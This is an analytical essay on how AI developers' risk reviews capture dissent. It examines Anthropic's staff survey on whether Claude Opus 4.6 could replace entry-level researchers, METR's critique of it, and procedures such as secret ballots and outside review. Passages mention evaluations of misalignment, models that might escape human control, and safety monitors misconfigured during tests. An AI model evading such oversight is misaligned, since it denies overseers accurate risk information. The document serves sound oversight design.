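Anthropic had reason to go back to the five, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a "yes", such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic says the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic about the model after reflecting.

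That is quite believable. Some staff reported that Opus 4.6, with some help, could finish an entry-level researcher's week-long task in under a day. They also found that it lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans. Whether such a model counts as a replacement for the researcher depends on how much help it may get.

Anthropic also had less to gain from a "no" than a company whose launch depended on one. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed the level of security it already applied to the model, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. It decided to publish a report on those risks anyway. It called its grounds for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

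### METR's objections

Anthropic summed up the survey in one sentence in its Risk Report of the same month: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed that part of the report under a nondisclosure agreement and found the sentence inaccurate.

Anthropic told METR that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different", which is not the same as answering no. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) proposes reporting 15 answers below 50% and one person who did not directly answer. METR originally rated the miscount a significant issue, meaning that it created real uncertainty but did not overturn the main conclusion. METR dropped the point from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

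METR also rated the answer options a significant issue. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% had to choose the same answer. If all 15 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have recorded the same result. The Risk Report concluded that the risk was very low, but the survey could only support the claim that staff thought there was a less than 50% chance that the threshold would be reached within three months.

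The wording of the survey also let staff guess which answer the company expected. The survey's title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the safety level associated with the threshold. The opening line neutrally described the survey as a main input to ruling that level "out or in", but the table with the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this label might lead people to understate what the model could do, though it considered the wording a minor issue.

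The sample of 16 was another minor issue. If the 15 people who ended up below 50% had been a random sample of technical staff, up to 18% of all technical staff could still have disagreed with them, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic chose the 16 for variety rather than at random, so that figure is only a rough guide.

A larger sample would not fix every problem, because even 1,600 employees could share the same mistake. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately. It was especially sceptical about asking people to predict the best performance of a model they had hardly used.

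METR also objected to the inference from the survey. Even if every employee was right to answer "no", an AI model could still speed up AI progress dramatically without replacing the researchers. It might run all the experiments and write all the code while humans only chose the direction of the research.

METR pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It rated this a minor issue too. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, although it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

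METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the Risk Report, namely its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In the summary it published on 8 May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report's evidence. The five who changed their answers may therefore have been right to do so, but the survey would have looked much the same if they had been wrong.

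### Checking only the alarming answers

Selective follow-up can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressure. Suppose 3 of the 16 staff truly think the threshold is met, and a tenth of all answers are mistakes, in either direction. On average, 2.7 of the three say "yes" and 0.3 say "no" by mistake. Of the other 13, 1.3 say "yes" by mistake, so the company sees four "yes" answers.

It then talks to those four people and corrects every mistake it finds. This removes the 1.3 mistaken "yes" answers and leaves 2.7. Nobody talks to the people who said "no", so the 0.3 mistaken "no" answers remain uncorrected.

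In this case the check helped, since 2.7 is closer to the true number than 4 is. When few people believe the threshold is met, most mistakes are false alarms, and it makes sense to look for them. With *k* true believers among the 16, the average number of "yes" answers is:

Before checking: 0.9*k* + 0.1(16 − *k*)

After checking only the "yes" answers: 0.9*k*

| Staff who truly think the threshold is met | "Yes" answers at first | After checking only those | After checking everyone |
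|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 12 |

The one-sided check makes the average more accurate when there are five believers or fewer, but generally makes it less accurate when there are six or more. It therefore works well when the model is clearly below the threshold and badly when opinion is divided, which is when a company most needs an accurate count. The check can also only lower the number of "yes" answers.

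Pressure to change answers would add to this bias. If a fifth of the people who meant their original answers changed them in the conversation, the 2.7 would fall to about 2.2, and the company could not distinguish those people from the ones who had misread the question.

Many more answers changed in the real survey than in this example. At least four of the 16 people, a quarter of the sample, later abandoned their first answer. If the question was that easy to misunderstand, some of the 11 who said "unlikely" may have misunderstood it too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant. The published accounts contain no record of a follow-up with them.

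Anthropic had good reason to question staff who gave inconsistent answers, but staff whose answers implied no danger could have been inconsistent too. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. If the person who said 700% also thought the model was unlikely to replace a junior colleague, Anthropic should have questioned that person as well. It could have sent all 16 respondents a clearer definition of the threshold and asked them to answer again. That would have corrected mistakes in both directions, and nobody would have had to defend an awkward answer alone.

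### What a survey can show about a vote

Anthropic asked the 16 employees what the model could do in their own field of work, not whether to release it, so they were not acting as a risk review committee. No number of "yes" answers would have blocked the launch, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision on the threshold. The employees could also have misunderstood the factual question they were asked. A committee member who votes against a launch after reading a long report is less likely to have misunderstood what the vote was about.

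But the company could tell who had given which answer, which is also what makes a named vote risky. The benefit was that Anthropic could learn that several of the five "yes" answers, out of 16, rested on a different idea of the threshold, which it could not have done with anonymous answers. Defenders of named votes point to the same benefit.

However, only employees who answered "likely" got a direct message and had to explain their answer. People learn which answer leads to extra work, even when the message is friendly. They often give way to a group that has no power over them, and here the questions came from their employer. If staff remember this at the next survey, it will affect their first answers, and nobody will be able to detect the effect.

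The case is therefore weak evidence that identifiable answers lead to pressure, and better evidence that they lead to unequal scrutiny. It also shows that a summary can omit doubts even when no one is trying to hide them. Anthropic published the first answers in the system card, but the sentence in the Risk Report did not mention that five people had initially disagreed. A chief executive who reads only a committee's final tally can miss similar doubts.

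### The later surveys

METR recommended four changes to the survey: an option such as "very unlikely" (under 1%) or a free choice of percentage, a larger sample, neutral wording, and a clear account of how long each person had used the model. It also wanted Anthropic to report other signs of faster AI progress. Its recommendations do not include a rule for follow-ups.

The next survey, on Claude Mythos Preview, had 18 respondents. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as the previous survey's had, but it did not hold one.

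Publishing the answers without questioning anyone was an improvement, because readers could see the doubts and judge the company's explanation. The change is hard to credit to METR, which had sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections on 25 March but finished its review only on 27 April. Anthropic gave no reason for skipping the follow-up. The sample grew by only two respondents. The card also does not list the answer options or describe how much each person had used the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone could answer "very unlikely".

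Anthropic could probably survey many more people. An article in The State of AI about the company's productivity figures mentions an internal poll of 130 research staff.

By April the survey also mattered less, because Anthropic's revised policy had changed the threshold to a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or that dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The change partly addresses METR's objection about acceleration, although Anthropic had revised the policy before METR finished its review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wanted another threshold between what Opus 4.6 could do and this much higher bar.

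Anthropic ruled out the new threshold mainly because of its everyday experience with Mythos Preview. The Responsible Scaling Officer made a qualitative judgement, based partly on conversations with employees. Conversations can reveal much more than a ticked box, but employees are at least as identifiable in them as they were in the survey, and an outside reviewer cannot count them. METR could correct the February report's summary of the survey because there were 16 answers to count.

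In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers, and in September it said much the same of Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August report, reports that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say AI could replace junior employees within several months. The two views are compatible, since a model might do a junior researcher's job and still be far from replacing the whole research staff.

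The August report also contained more of the other evidence METR had asked for. Anthropic had built a test called CoBench from problems its staff had already solved, to measure how often a model could find the root cause. An unreleased model, "Model 2", scored 62.8%, below the 85% that Anthropic thought would indicate a full substitute for its researchers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also saw signs that its models were getting faster at automated research. A test like CoBench does not depend on what employees are willing to say, but someone at the company still has to choose the problems and decide what score is too high.

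## Which procedures bring minority objections into the open?

Anthropic had its five employees' first answers on file before it questioned them. In an ordinary meeting, a member who has a doubt and keeps quiet leaves no such record. Companies can bring these doubts into the open at several points, from the days before a meeting to the years after it. Some of the better-tested changes need little more than a form and a secretary.

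### Before the meeting

In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member received all the facts, 83% of the groups picked the candidate the researchers had designed to be best. In other groups, the researchers split up that candidate's good points so that each member saw only some of them. The four members together still had all the facts, but fewer than a quarter of these groups picked the best candidate.

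Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that all members knew than of the facts that only one member knew. When the facts were divided among members, groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than when every member had all the facts.

A fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up, partly because fewer people can mention it. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of bringing it up. If all seven members of a committee know it, the chance that somebody mentions it is 92% (1 − 0.7⁷ = 0.92), compared with 30% if only one member knows it. This difference arises even if nobody is afraid or wants to conform. The only member who knows a fact could easily be an engineer who knows that a monitor was off during one safety test.

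A committee can even up those chances by having each member write down their concerns about the model before the meeting, along with how likely they think it is to be too dangerous. The closest tested procedure is the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous written estimates, read a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and the same in two. Many of the subjects were students answering questions that needed no special expertise, so the result may not carry over to specialists reading a safeguards report.

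Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned each other's preferences before a discussion paid less attention to the facts raised in it and made worse decisions. The secretary should therefore circulate reviewers' concerns before the discussion, but not their verdicts.

Disagreement itself is useful, though. In an earlier experiment with 135 three-person groups, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members disagreed at the start solved such problems more often than groups that agreed on a wrong answer, even when no member started with the right answer. A secretary could tell the members that they disagree without revealing who thinks what.

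Writing takes each member some hours. A company's lawyers may also dislike a file of dated doubts that a court could later demand.

### During the meeting

The easiest change to the meeting is for the chair to speak last. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers trained some group leaders to state their preferred solution early and others to wait until everyone had spoken. The groups whose leaders waited proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts.

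Holding back can also have a drawback for the chair. James Larson and colleagues found in 1998 that groups with participative leaders discussed more information, but that directive leaders more often repeated facts that only one person had known. Such repetition helps a group remember those facts. A good chair would therefore press the group to discuss the evidence before giving an opinion on the verdict. Waiting will do little, however, if everyone heard that opinion before the meeting.

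Another common suggestion is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the proposal. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged.

A sincere dissenter is even more useful than an assigned devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) had people discuss a personal injury case with someone who took a minority position, either sincerely or as an assigned devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any of the several versions of the advocate they tested. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more support for what they already believed.

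A sincere objector can also lose influence when colleagues treat them as a devil's advocate. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the Johnson administration, described in 1968 how this happened to George Ball, a senior official who opposed escalation in Vietnam. Ball felt he had done his duty and the others felt they had heard the other side, but the escalation continued.

If the written judgements contain a real doubt, the committee should spend its time discussing it, and appoint a devil's advocate only when nobody has any doubts. It can also make criticism everybody's job. Tom Postmes and colleagues gave some groups a warm-up task that encouraged critical discussion and others one that encouraged agreement. The critical groups later put more weight on facts that only one member knew, and made better decisions. This approach suits a risk review committee because no individual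 has to volunteer to be the critic.

### At the vote

Members who vote at the same time, as the FDA's panels have done since 2007, cannot copy one another's votes. But their superiors can still see who objected unless the ballot is secret.

American courts-martial are a relevant precedent because their members have ranks and careers in the same organisation. They vote by secret written ballot, and the most junior member counts the votes. The rules also forbid anyone to use superior rank to control how the others judge. The armed forces evidently thought that people who take orders from one another needed this protection, but the precedent doesn't show how much it changes verdicts.

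A company can also keep votes secret at first and disclose later who cast them. Members could sign their ballots and hand them to a secretary outside leadership's control, who would seal them for two years. Members who only skimmed the report would eventually have to defend their votes, but during the launch nobody could hold an objection against the member who raised it. The drawback is that leadership could not ask objectors which test to run again, and would learn this only if they put it in writing separately.

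In another version, members vote by secret ballot before the discussion and by name after it. If four members object in the first vote and one in the second, either the discussion persuaded three people or they were unwilling to object under their own names. A board that sees both counts cannot tell from them which happened, but it has a reason to ask.

The number of objections that should stop a model depends partly on how many objectors stay silent. As in the earlier example, suppose seven advisers each privately object with probability 0.6 if a model is too dangerous and 0.2 if it is not. The table gives the chance of reaching each number of objections when every objector speaks up and when two fifths stay silent.

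| Objections needed | Dangerous model, all speak | Dangerous model, two fifths silent | Safe model, all speak | Safe model, two fifths silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 96% | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 98% | 78% | 42% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 49% | 15% | 4% |
| 4 | 71% | 22% | 3% | 0.5% |

On a seven-member panel, blocking a release takes four objections under simple majority rule and three if release needs five approvals. Members who keep their objections to themselves do great harm under majority rule, but hardly any when one objection is enough to block. However, a single-member veto would also stop most of the safe models. One member should therefore be able to require a small step, such as repeating a test, but not block release permanently.

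Giving each member a veto can also make those with doubts less willing to object. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about unanimous juries in 1998. When one objection is enough to block a model, a member's vote decides the outcome only if the other six all approve. If the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous beforehand, and the six judged independently, their approvals make it 64 times as likely to be safe as dangerous. The member's own doubt divides those odds by three, leaving about 21 to 1 in favour of safety. A member who reasons like this will approve, and the other six may be doing the same. Members have less reason to hold back from ordering one more test, since doing so mistakenly wastes only a few days.

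### What medical ethics boards must do

For decades, US federal regulations (45 CFR part 46) have required institutional review boards (IRBs) to have some of these safeguards.

Section 46.107 requires the board to have at least five members, including at least one whose concerns are mainly scientific and at least one whose concerns are mainly non-scientific. The board also needs an unaffiliated member, who has no other tie to the institution and no immediate family there. The non-scientist and the unaffiliated member can be the same person. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

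Under section 46.108, a full meeting needs a majority of the members, including a non-scientist, and approval needs a majority of those present. Section 46.115 requires the minutes to record attendance, the numbers voting for, against and abstaining, the reasons for any refusal or required change, and a summary of the disputed issues and how the board resolved them. The minutes need not give names, so a secret ballot would satisfy the rule.

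Under Section 46.112, an institution's officials may reject a study that its institutional review board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not. OpenAI's leadership can reject a model that its internal reviewers have approved and can also approve one that they have not.

The quorum rule lets a seven-member board meet with only four members, three of whom can approve a study. The unaffiliated member doesn't have to be present.

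In *The Silent Majority* (2012), Philip Candilis and colleagues studied institutional review board meetings at eight leading American medical centres. The chairs and the members assigned to review a proposal contributed substantially to the discussion, while the other members contributed little. Giving an outsider a seat therefore doesn't guarantee that the outsider will contribute. Assigning every member part of the evidence to report on would probably help more.

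Laura Stark sat in on institutional review board (IRB) meetings for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). Members had to give colleagues a reason to believe them, and professional expertise usually carried more weight than personal experience. A lay member may therefore voice an objection without persuading the board. Stark also found that boards relied heavily on their own earlier decisions. This keeps their decisions consistent, but a committee that once accepted a weak safeguard may go on accepting it.

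Nor can minutes rescue a poor discussion. Coast kept them when it approved the GAO's imaginary gel.

### Written dissents and anonymous reports

A written dissent keeps an objection on record after the meeting ends. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most developed systems for this. An employee who disagrees with an agency position can file a "differing professional opinion". Managers then appoint a panel, with one member chosen from a list the employee proposes. The panel writes a report, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. Staff asked to sign off on a document they disagree with can also refuse and attach their reasons.

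Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014, but he received a reasoned answer that outsiders could later read. No published rule entitles a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to such an answer.

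The process is slow for a company that releases a model every few weeks, and it does not remove the fear of speaking up. In a 2018 internal study of reprisal at the agency, some employees who had raised differing views said they had suffered for it.

Anonymous reporting is meant to deal with that fear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since 8 July, lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and at least one recipient is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting and to update the board on these reports every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff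 from raising safety concerns in public.

But the channel covers breaches of the policy, so a reviewer who thinks everyone followed the rules and still reached the wrong verdict has no breach to report. That reviewer would do better to use the internal feedback on Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company judges how dangerous its models are. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback before they decide, and must pass it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The policy does not require them to pass on each person's comments word for word.

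OpenAI's framework lets employees raise concerns about violations and about how the company implements the framework, using a Raising Concerns Policy that includes an anonymous hotline. Schuett and colleagues had pointed out that staff will use a whistleblowing contact only if they know about it and trust it, and that at least one person handling the reports needs relevant experience. After the firings of October 2026, OpenAI staff may be less likely to trust the company's reporting channels than to know about them.

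Anonymity also works much better in a company of thousands than in a committee of seven. Suppose that six members each object to one model in ten, while the seventh, a known sceptic, objects to half of them. A secret ballot produces exactly one objection. Using only these habits, the chief executive can work out that the sceptic cast it with a probability of 60%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 6 × 0.1) = 0.6

If an objection comes with a reason, it may be much easier to work out who objected, since perhaps only one member has ever worked on the monitor in question. A unanimous result reveals how everyone voted.

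Survey researchers sometimes protect respondents by adding random noise to their answers. Each committee member could toss a coin in private, answer truthfully on heads, and on tails toss again to pick "approve" or "object" at random, so that nobody could be sure what a given answer meant. But with seven members, a committee in which nobody objected would still record 1.75 objections on average, and correcting for the coin tosses would leave a typical error of more than two objections. It is simpler for the secretary to report only whether the objections reached the number that triggers further review.

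### Drawing lots and choosing outsiders

These procedures don't help if everyone on the committee thinks alike. One remedy is to draw some members by lot from a pool of qualified staff. If 8 of the 40 people in the pool have serious doubts about a model, a draw of three will include at least one of them about half the time, and a draw of seven will do so 82% of the time. The chief executive no longer picks these members individually but can still influence who is in the pool.

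American appeals courts, which generally assign judges to three-member panels at random, offer some evidence that one member with different views can affect a group's decisions. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller found in 1998 that when legal doctrine went against the political leanings of a panel's majority, the panel followed the doctrine nearly twice as often if the third judge had opposing leanings. They suggested that this judge acts as a potential whistleblower, because a dissent would expose the majority's departure from doctrine. That mechanism depends on published dissents, which a risk review committee lacks.

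If members served a single, non-renewable term, leadership could not drop those it finds difficult at renewal. Single terms made European human rights judges less deferential to their governments. Choosing members by lot and limiting them to one term both reduce expertise, so a company would probably want to fill only some of the seats this way.

Outsiders can also review the company's reasoning without joining the committee. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the external reviewers the company chooses, and it can ask for a review of any Risk Report. The Trust cannot name reviewers itself. Anthropic also rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, or whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them.

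These rules address both invitation and pay, and they are stricter than anything OpenAI has published about the SAG, but they have gaps. A full external review is compulsory only if a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic itself judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, although the Trust's power to request a review partly makes up for this.

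Timing is a larger problem. The two officers approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but does not yet require this.

### What METR could publish

An outside reviewer can make its objections public only to the extent its contract allows. METR, which examined Anthropic's staff survey, worked under terms that changed considerably during 2026.

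| Published by METR | Subject | Could Anthropic veto it? | Could Anthropic redact it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Automated research, February Risk Report | Yes | Yes | No redactions |
| 20 October | Misaligned models, August Risk Report | Yes | Yes | No redactions |
| 5 November | AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research | No | Yes | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

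Under the pilot terms, METR could say publicly at any point that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

Anthropic still had that veto in October. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) says that METR changed some wording and improved its methodology after comments from the company, but did not change its conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An unused veto may still make a reviewer cautious, but METR was plainly willing to criticise Anthropic.

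By then Anthropic had agreed to better terms for later work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's and that METR would publish its results. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six people, with company hardware and a place to work. According to the article's headline, Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the risk analysis.

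The first results under the new terms came in November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed their early warning threshold by then. Such a doubt can disappear inside a company. METR put it in the first lines of its summary, though the review appeared nearly four months after 15 July and so could influence only later decisions.

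METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the redacted material, which often had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason is respectable, but readers still have to take METR's interpretation largely on trust.

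Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if outside evaluators share their verdicts but not their evidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator cannot check a company's claims against a standard, as an accountant would. Other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether the evaluator is right. By this argument, replacing a company's own verdict with an outside evaluator's helps less than it first appears if the evidence stays private.

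METR also depends on the companies it evaluates, because it cannot do the work unless they give it access. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had shaped the pilot's terms, which included a "silent exit option". A law requiring companies to give evaluators access would reduce that dependence more than any rule about METR's finances could.

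Outside review may even weaken the internal committee. Schuett and colleagues warned that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board's work, and a committee could come to rely on an outside evaluator in the same way. The committee should therefore submit its own verdict before it sees METR's.

### A seven-member committee, rebuilt

If OpenAI rebuilt the SAG as a committee of seven, it could combine these remedies as follows, with a secretary appointed by the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to run the procedure.

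| Change | Failure it addresses | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Three invited experts, two staff drawn by lot and two outsiders approved by the SSC, each for a single three-year term | Leadership picks and renews agreeable people | Some members know less, and a poor choice stays |
| Each member studies one part of the evidence and writes down worries and a probability of danger | Facts that one person knows never come up | Hours of extra work |
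| The secretary circulates the worries without names, and the chair speaks last | Members follow the chair or one another | Subject and style may give the writer away |
| Any member can have one test repeated | A lone objector has no power | Several days' delay |
| Members vote at once in secret, and the secretary announces only whether three objected | Members fear their superiors | Leadership learns less about small minorities |
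| Three objections send the model to an outside reviewer | A majority outvotes a justified doubt | Needless reviews of safe models |
| Leadership can overrule the committee only with a written reply to the SSC, which opens the signed ballots after two years | Nobody answers for ignoring a warning, or for a careless vote | More paperwork, and managers may prefer to settle things orally |

The outsiders' pay should come from a budget that the SSC controls and should not depend on their verdict, because auditors in Gujarat became more honest once they were paid from a central pool and engineers checked their work. The five employees would still hold equity, which this design does not address.

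The earlier table gives a rough idea of the gains. Suppose a committee reviews 100 models, ten of which are too dangerous. Under a named majority vote in which two fifths of objectors stay silent, it would stop about two of the ten and almost none of the safe models. If three objections in a secret ballot were enough to trigger outside review, and every member voted frankly, the committee would refer nine of the ten, along with about 13 of the 90 safe models. If secrecy reassured no one and two fifths of objectors still stayed silent, it would refer five of the ten.

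Whether 13 unnecessary reviews are too many depends on how long each takes. If each took two weeks, they would annoy the product teams but be unlikely to ruin the company. OpenAI accepted a longer interruption to some of Astra's training in the summer of 2026.

A lone objector can get a problem checked without the committee's agreement. For example, one of the two members drawn by lot might notice that staff ran a key test with the production monitor set wrongly. If the other six see nothing wrong, a vote would not reach three objections. Instead, the member writes the problem down, the secretary circulates it, and staff repeat the test. If the model passes, the launch is delayed by a few days. If it fails, the other six know that before they vote.
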